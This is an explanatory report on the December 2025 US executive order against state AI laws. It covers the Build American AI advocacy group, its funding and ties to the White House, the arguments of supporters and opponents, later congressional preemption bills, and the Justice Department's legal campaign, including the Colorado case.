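# Build American AI and the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

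## Build American AI, the White House and the events that led to the order

Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", is meant to keep US states from each regulating artificial intelligence in their own way. President Donald Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice that year declined to pass a law restraining the states. The order directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states that have them.

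Build American AI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a single federal AI policy in place of state laws. It began in 2025 as the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives. In the weeks before the signing, it ran national advertising for the goal that the order pursues, and it later welcomed the order. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, led the White House's push for the same goal. The record of how closely the group and the White House worked together is mixed, partly because White House officials had quarrelled openly with the group's parent committee.

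### Preemption and the limits of an executive order

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. A valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress could end the enforcement of state AI laws by passing a statute that preempts them. A federal agency can sometimes do the same by regulation. It generally needs express or implied authority from Congress to do so, as Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI.

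An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to announce policy goals and to tell officials how to use powers they already hold, but it does not cancel a state law. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the press, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop." The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* that an early draft of the order would lack the force of law and would do nothing until agencies acted on it.

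So no state AI law lapsed on 11 December. The order can achieve its aims only through a court ruling, an agency rule authorized by statute, a new act of Congress, or a state's decision to give way rather than lose money.

### Leading the Future and its nonprofit

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The courts allowed them on the theory that money poses no danger of corruption if a candidate never directly controls it. The Brennan Center summarises this theory sceptically.

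A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and run advertising on issues without naming its donors. It may also spend on elections, as long as this is not most of what it does. Journalists often call these groups "dark money". Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that such a group discloses its total income and spending only in an annual report to the tax authorities, though advertising in a federal race or a gift to a PAC also appears in FEC records.

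The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a claimed $100 million. It planned to back friendly candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its early supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm.

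The committee and its affiliates told NOTUS that they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. By April 2026 they had raised more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Build American AI was set up to run issue advertising, which a super PAC is less suited to do. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, which reported the launch, said the ads would support the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and in the states, while the midterm races would be left to the super PAC. A person familiar with the plans put the advertising budget at eight figures up to the spring of 2026. Nathan Leamer became the group's executive director.

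Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), so only part of its finances is public. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reported that, according to FEC data, the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. It was by then fronting a $10 million campaign, so either the super PAC or other donors paid for much of the campaign directly, or much of the money was paid out later. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The super PAC's FEC filings would show any further transfers to the group, but not gifts made directly by AI companies or their executives.

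Build American AI has also advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer went through Google's and Meta's advertising records and found that the group had bought most of the list. Its advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help the US "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. By the beginning of March 2026, they had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000. If all the names came that way, each cost $1.00 to $1.20, and the group gained about one name for every 20 to 24 views. Leading the Future's leaders have since put the list at close to a million, but the spending figures stop in March, so the cost of the later names is unknown.

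The people on the list appear to be real, and paying to find supporters is common in American politics. But the list does not show how many of them would do anything further, or even knew what they were supporting. Some of the advertisements said that "Congress must act now", which could be mistaken for a call for stricter rules. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". Carson is hardly neutral, since Public First Action's only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic and the group spends against Leading the Future in elections. The list could still be useful even if few people on it did anything further. Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created, built a similar list before the 2024 election, and it let the industry speak of "crypto voters" where critics saw a few rich executives.

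### David Sacks

Sacks was the White House special advisor for AI and crypto, and the press usually called him the "AI czar". He was a special government employee, a temporary role limited to 130 days of service in any 365. In a letter questioning whether Sacks had kept to that limit, Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that such employees work under looser ethics rules and may take private pay while they serve.

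Sacks's part in the order is well documented. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described him as its champion. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed the order, accused Sacks of misleading the president on preemption after failing twice in Congress. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the special advisor a role in all six of its operative sections. The Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and every agency that reviews its grants are to consult the advisor. The advisor and the president's science adviser are also to jointly draft the bill that the administration wants from Congress.

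Sacks left before most of this was finished. He said on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee was over and that he would become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Reuters reported. The council is advisory and has no staff role in carrying out the order. By mid-2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks on preemption, was the person "carrying the torch" for Sacks's agenda inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

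### From the Senate vote to the signing

The first attempt at preemption in 2025 was a moratorium in that summer's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws specific to AI. The House passed a ten-year version, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported. Its backers in the Senate cut the term to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The senators were less united than the tally suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted with the majority once defeat was certain and promised to try again, as Axios noted in *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025).

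The second attempt came in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which tends to attract unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. On 18 November Trump backed the idea on Truth Social, writing that the country must have "one Federal Standard" rather than 50 sets of state rules. The same day, Leamer posted a picture of himself at the White House and wrote that he was there to discuss "the need for a national AI framework". CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* reported the visit six days later.

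A draft executive order began to circulate on 19 November. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the six-page document, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which already contained most of the mechanisms in the final order. The draft's tone was harsher than the final order's. It singled out California's new law on AI safety disclosures as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe, and blamed state laws on advocates of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed order drops both passages. Unlike the draft, it also exempts some subjects, including child safety, from the bill that the administration is to propose. The White House called talk of an order speculation, and reportedly held the draft back while Congress argued over the defence bill.

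Build American AI's campaign started on Monday 24 November. Leading the Future put $10 million into television, digital and social media advertising. According to a memo seen by CNBC, lawmakers' offices would receive 10,000 calls that week alone. Leamer spoke of "broad public demand for congressional action". That afternoon, Trump signed a separate AI order, the Genesis Mission, on the use of AI in government science.

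Eight days later, the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill had failed. Democrats and several Republicans, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had opposed the measure throughout. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Law, in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), called the outcome a failure for a coalition of technology companies that Sacks backed.

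The White House then returned to the order, and on 8 December Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order within days. Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* that conservative populists, who thought the plan would benefit AI companies at the expense of the states, took two alternative drafts to the White House that week without success. Trump signed the order on Thursday 11 December, with Cruz and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the Oval Office.

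The order directs the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list are to lose access to part of the federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows, and other agencies are to consider similar conditions on their grants. The two federal commissions are to look for ways existing or new federal rules might override state laws, and the White House is to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt those laws outright.

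### How closely the two sides worked together

Build American AI and the White House clearly wanted the same thing. When Leading the Future launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that its positions would mostly match Sacks's, and Axios wrote that Build American AI's stance on state laws "mirrors" Trump's. The group used this in its advertising, asking viewers in one ad to "support President Trump's call for a national standard". None of this required contact with the White House, though, because Trump had made his call publicly on Truth Social.

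Leamer's visit is better evidence, because it puts the group's director at the White House on the day Trump went public, but it is still weak. It rests on Leamer's own post, and CNBC's account does not name anyone Leamer met. The visit is also unlikely to have shaped the draft order, which was circulating a day later and had presumably taken some time to write. A meeting about the coming fight in Congress would fit the dates just as well.

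The group's campaign was aimed at Congress. Its calls went to lawmakers' offices, and Leamer asked for congressional action. By then the leaked draft had been public for five days. This counts against the idea that the campaign was a publicity effort for the order. It counts much less against cooperation in general, because in late November the White House was also pressing Congress to put preemption into a bill, so for those few weeks the group and the administration were lobbying lawmakers for the same clause.

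A quarrel the month before is harder to reconcile with a close partnership. In October 2025 NBC News reported that White House officials were angry with Leading the Future, which had launched without consulting them, planned to support Democrats as well as Republicans, and had a former Schumer aide as one of its two leaders. Democrats needed to gain only a handful of seats to take the House. An official told NBC that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The threat was awkward for several donors, especially Marc Andreessen, who had been advising Trump.

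The anger was about elections, and Build American AI does not run candidates' campaigns. That may be why its director could visit the White House a few weeks after the warning. Still, the administration's allies formed their own group. At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) with a claimed $100 million to spend on Trump's AI agenda. Sacks publicly endorsed it, saying it would "play a critical role". Fox News, in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, described it as closely aligned with the president. According to Transformer, people saw the new group as the answer to the problem of Leading the Future's Democrats.

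Innovation Council Action has been slow to emerge as a rival. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer could find no record of election spending by the group and no advertisements on Google or Meta. One of the group's officers had filed to dissolve it on 29 April and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson maintained that the reports of its spending plans were accurate. By then, Leading the Future had put more than $22 million into the midterm primaries. Sacks's endorsement is therefore better evidence of whom the White House wanted to work with than of which group was active.

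No source shows that Build American AI helped write the order. Accounts of how the order came about name other people and do not mention Leamer or the group. Bloomberg Law credits Sacks and months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Trump spoke of consulting technology executives, apparently including Apple's Tim Cook.

Some evidence links the order to Andreessen Horowitz, one of the super PAC's main funders. In September 2025 the firm published Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), which argued that some state AI laws are unconstitutional because they burden trade between the states too heavily. Two months later the draft order told the new task force to sue on the ground that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", and Transformer pointed out the similarity when it published the draft. The signed order keeps the phrase.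 The similarity is suggestive but not proof, since Bullock observed at the time that a number of commentators had been making the same argument for months. Even if the paper did influence the order, that influence need not have come through Build American AI, because Andreessen Horowitz was lobbying on preemption in its own name.

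## The arguments of the order's supporters and opponents

Build American AI welcomed the order in December 2025. Leamer argued that the country needed one rulebook for AI instead of 50, and that states could still protect consumers. Trump and the order's other backers in Washington made similar arguments and also cited competition with China.

### The case for the order

At the signing, Trump said that companies want to be in the United States but could not manage it if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", Axios reported. That overstates the difficulty, because several of the best-known state laws require companies to disclose information, not to obtain approval. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post summaries of their models' training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).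 Keeping up with differing disclosure rules still costs companies money.

Senator Cruz, speaking about China, said that the values of whichever country wins the AI race will affect all of AI, and that he did not want those values to be "surveillance and centralized control". This is a reason for the US to want to lead in AI, but it does not show how much state laws slow American companies down. Sacks described the order's purpose more narrowly, saying that child safety rules would stay and that the administration would push back on "the most onerous examples of state regulations", as SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025) reported. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union countered Cruz's argument by saying that America will not win the AI race if the AI that its employers, schools and hospitals use is "hallucinatory, unreliable,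 and dangerous".

The opening section of the order, printed in the Federal Register, contains three complaints about state laws. The most familiar is that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts* cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that every state considered AI legislation in 2025 and 38 adopted about 100 measures in total. That total is a poor measure of the burden on a typical start-up, because it covers AI legislation in general and many laws apply only to certain companies or uses.

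Another complaint is that states force "ideological bias" into AI models. The only law the order names is Colorado's, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", including unequal effects on protected groups. The reasoning is that if a model's accurate answers affected two groups differently, its developer would have to make them less accurate to obey the law. The order says only that the Colorado law "may even" have this effect. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

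The remaining complaint is that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. This is a constitutional argument, which a court could accept against one state's law and reject against another's. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws, by contrast, applies to any subject on which states make their own rules, however sensible each rule is. It is more an argument for Congress to act than a reason for a court to strike down a law.

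Leamer also claimed, incorrectly, that the order "sets forth a clear national AI standard". The order places no duties on AI developers, and its opening section treats a national standard as something the administration must still obtain with Congress. The action against state laws is meant to cover the period "until such a national standard exists". The closest provision to a standard is section 6, which tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether to adopt a federal rule on reporting and disclosure. Leamer may have meant the order's stated policy of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", but that is an aim rather than a rule companies must follow.

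Leamer's assurance about consumers is better founded, but only partly. The order targets "State AI laws" without defining the term, so a state's general law against fraud is probably safe. State laws written specifically to protect consumers from AI are still exposed, and the order's short list of exempt subjects does not include consumer protection.

### The objections

Some opponents argued that the president lacked the power to do what the order was advertised as doing. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Brad Carson predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". Carson co-leads Public First Action and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI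 safeguards. *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, which MacKenzie published for the nonprofit, quotes Carson as calling the order's reading of the Constitution's commerce clause "flimsy" and saying venture capitalists had "cooked up" the theory in the previous six months, apparently a reference to Andreessen Horowitz's September paper.

This objection is stronger against the order's publicity than against its text, which relies on lawsuits and existing agency powers. Butler and Carson also predict that the lawsuits and agency actions will fail.

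Whether or not the order is lawful, a second group of critics objects that it targets state protections and offers nothing in their place. The Heat Initiative, a child safety group, and Carson both made this complaint. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made it most strongly, saying the order would "mean no AI safeguards", and accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con".

Newsom was wrong about the order's immediate effect. But if the Justice Department won all its cases, the states' rules would be gone, and nothing in the order would replace them. California would lose more than most states. Its AI laws cover catastrophic risks from advanced models, sexually explicit deepfakes, watermarks on AI-generated content, performers' digital likenesses and protections against self-harm. Security Management judged that the administration could use the order against most of these laws.

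Some conservatives objected too. Bannon called preemption "AI Amnesty", and a scholar at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the order. Axios reported that some Republican governors shared the populists' concern for states' rights. That concern is about who gets to decide, so a conservative can raise it without liking California's laws. Conservative opposition also makes preemption harder to pass, because its sponsors cannot count on every Republican vote.

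Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, helped lead the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He would welcome a federal standard but thinks states should not be stopped from acting before there is one, a position many of the order's opponents could share.

The two sides disagree less about whether the country should have a federal standard than about when and how completely it should displace state law. The order's supporters want to restrain the states immediately because they think state laws are already doing harm and Congress is slow. Opponents want federal protections in place first. The sequence affects bargaining, because companies that have already escaped state regulation have less reason to accept federal regulation.

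The other disagreement is whether a federal standard should be a floor, meaning a minimum for every developer that states may add to, or a ceiling that states may not exceed. The order points towards a ceiling, since it calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard and a framework that forbids state laws in conflict with that policy. A floor would address the fear of losing protections, but it would do little to reduce the patchwork of state laws, because each state could still set its own stricter rules.

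### Section 8 and its exemptions

Section 8 of the order calls for the White House to recommend a bill to Congress, but the recommendation must not propose preempting state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The data centre exemption does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the White House could still propose changes to how states approve such projects. The administration may also exempt other subjects.

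These exemptions apply only to that recommendation. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and federal funding contain no such exemptions. The Justice Department could therefore sue over a state law on children's use of chatbots without departing from the order, and the Commerce Department could put the same law on its list. When Sacks said that child safety rules would remain in place, he was describing how officials intended to use their discretion, not a guarantee in the order.

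Even within the recommendation, the exemptions cover only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so officials could decline to exempt a child safety law that they considered unconstitutional. The exemptions also do not bind Congress, which can preempt more or less than the White House asks for.

### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, again seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". Leamer praised the framework as a template for Congress. On the day it was published, EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

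In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) described it as an answer to the White House's call for a federal standard. The draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013 and part of the state's watermarking law. Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

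Unlike the order, the draft offered federal rules to replace at least some of what it removed. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

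Critics thought it was a bad exchange. Carson said the draft turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

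Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. The Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would exempt general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

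The bill also offered more safety oversight in return. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside bodies to assess their safety measures continuously, and the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors still spoke of avoiding a patchwork of state laws, but they no longer presented start-ups as the companies that needed relief. One of them, Scott Franklin of Florida, stressed that the bill covered "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

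Carson welcomed some of the changes, but the argument about timing came up again over the bill. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market in outside safety assessments would take years to build. States could therefore lose their power over audits well before any federal audit took place. The bill also narrowed the preemption clause but dropped its three-year limit, making it permanent.

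*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October many Democrats regarded the bill as a nonstarter because of preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for federal oversight of advanced models that did not mention preemption. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied that there would be "no compromise or effective national AI governance framework" until Cantwell took preemption seriously. Thierer was treating preemption as a condition for federal regulation, which gives those who want regulation a reason not to concede preemption early.

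The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with what the summary calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, whereas the July bill had set a ceiling on state protections. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult, since a state might require faster incident reports but lighter audits. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

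As of 4 December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The July version remains in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Any successor will need Republican votes, and Scalise said in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do".

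### Leading the Future and its critics move closer

The rival campaigns are closer on preemption than their election spending suggests. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto denied in July that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. The group backed the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York's lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. But Bores had pushed for a tougher version, and largely for that reason the group spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, which he lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

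Hochul's changes brought the New York law closer to California's, and similar laws in two big states are less of a patchwork than different ones. The group's support for the law is therefore compatible with wanting one rulebook, but it is equally compatible with preferring a weaker law. Either way, the group has accepted that a state may regulate advanced AI before Congress does, which is hard to reconcile with the order's claim that curbing such laws could not wait.

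Carson made the opposite concession, telling CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington dealt with the problems of AI in a "comprehensive" way. A month earlier, Carson had called the June draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", and later in July Carson criticized the FRONTIER Act's version. The concession therefore depends heavily on the word "comprehensive", and neither of the bills Carson had seen by then was comprehensive enough.

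## The AI Litigation Task Force and the legal case against state AI laws

The administration could already challenge state AI laws in court while Congress argued over preemption. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a minimally burdensome national framework. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a Justice Department memo to all staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

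The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force. Its other members come from the department's senior offices, the Office of the Solicitor General, and the Civil Division, which handles most of the government's non-criminal cases. The task force must consult four White House officials "from time to time" about which state laws to challenge. Sacks was one of the four, so he could advise on targets but not veto them. He had left by the time the department first moved against a state AI law, in April.

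Section 3 lists three grounds for a lawsuit: a state law may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations may preempt it, or it may be "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. The last is a catch-all that covers, for example, free speech or equal protection claims.

An executive order cannot override state law, so the task force cannot win in court merely by showing that a law conflicts with the order's policy. It must show that each law it challenges violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law.

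### The commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant commerce clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. It mainly bars protectionism, so a state may not favour its own businesses by burdening competitors elsewhere. The order's complaint that states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" depends on a broader version of the doctrine, under which a law can be invalid because of its effects on other states even if it treats local and outside companies alike.

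The Supreme Court made that broader version harder to use in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, and they lost. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) interprets Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Even those who make the commerce argument against state AI laws usually accept that the laws do not discriminate in this way.

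They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The law in that case required cantaloupes grown in Arizona to be packed there, and its only purpose was to help the state's growers. Andreessen Horowitz applied the same test to AI in a September 2025 paper, arguing that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to make people much safer, so their benefits could not justify the burden on interstate commerce.

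Bullock expects this argument to fail against the laws that advocates of preemption most often cite. Whether the RAISE Act would make New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment that the state's legislature has already made. Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". The Court in *Pike* also pointed out that the case did not involve safety, a field in which it had long accepted local regulation. Bullock does not rule out success against other laws. A state that put heavy duties on outside developers and exempted its own would probably lose.

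The government's best reply is that *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place. Six of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions that kept it, and four of those six would have sent the pork producers' claim back to a lower court. The government could add that the argument is stronger for AI than for pork. A farmer can in principle raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest to another, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. A state rule on how to build the model therefore applies everywhere in practice.

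This reply is strongest against a state law that would force changes to the model itself, and much weaker against one that mainly requires paperwork. California's safety law, SB 53, requires developers to write safety protocols, but according to Bullock, every leading developer already publishes protocols of this kind. It would be difficult to persuade a judge that this burden is clearly excessive.

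### The FCC and FTC routes

A simpler problem with suing on the ground that federal regulations preempt a state law is that few federal regulations on AI exist. Bullock added that a company facing high costs under a state law could bring such a case without the Justice Department, but in December 2025 knew of no company that had done so against the best-known state laws. Sections 6 and 7 of the order try to address the shortage of federal regulations by asking two federal commissions for material that the task force could use.

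Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates services such as telephone and broadcasting, to open a proceeding on whether AI models need a federal standard for reporting and disclosure. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, and its likely targets are SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Unlike the order, such a regulation could override those laws if Congress has given the FCC the power to issue it.

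Congress probably has not given the FCC the power to preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that the commission was "taking a look" at whether the Act gives it that power, but Bullock found that almost all specialists think it does not, including Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less receptive to creative readings of old statutes. The Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and it expects Congress to authorize an agency clearly before the agency takes on a question of major importance.

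The FCC chairman has 90 days to open the proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list of onerous state laws. The list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department had still not released it seven weeks later, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note for clients of the law firm Jenner & Block.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 of the order directed the commission's chairman to issue a policy statement by 11 March explaining when that ban preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

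The theory builds on the order's claim that laws like Colorado's could push developers to replace accurate answers with false ones. Under this theory, a company that sells false answers deceives its customers, which federal law forbids. Federal law therefore preempts the state law, because the state law requires what federal law prohibits.

Bullock also thinks Colorado's law was bad, but doubts that this reasoning works even there. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so it could require a false answer only if some other valid law already did. A false answer is also not necessarily deceptive, because a company can tell customers enough to keep them from being misled, and Colorado's law required extensive disclosure. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used the ban on deception to override a state's civil rights or consumer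 protection law.

The FTC's proposed statement came out in July 2026, about four months late. It specifically mentioned Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Broadband Breakfast reported EPIC's objection that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That is too broad, because regulations that Congress has authorized can override state laws, but it is a good objection to a policy statement, which gives an agency's view of the law and generally cannot preempt anything. Companies and the task force could still cite the statement in court, but a judge could disagree with it.

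### Colorado and the first intervention

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the only state law the order named, and it became the Justice Department's first target. The law, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

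The law also required developers to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Businesses using the system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and tell people when it had played a part in a decision about them. By 2026, Governor Polis, who had signed the law, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce it, had both expressed reservations. Lawmakers had failed to agree on amendments and had delayed its start until 30 June that year.

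Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It claimed the law violated free speech, was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

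The department took up only the equal protection claim. It argued that the law compelled discrimination, because developers who are liable for unintended differences between groups will adjust their models' outputs by race, sex or religion, and so treat people differently because of those traits. It also argued that the law permitted discrimination by exempting systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

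The argument about compelled discrimination has the same weakness as the FTC's theory, because Colorado's definition covered only differences that were already unlawful. A ruling for the department would also have cast doubt on rules far outside AI, since federal employment law has long made employers liable for some unintended disparities. The argument about the exemption is more closely tied to the text of Colorado's law, but winning it might have achieved less, because a court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the law in force.

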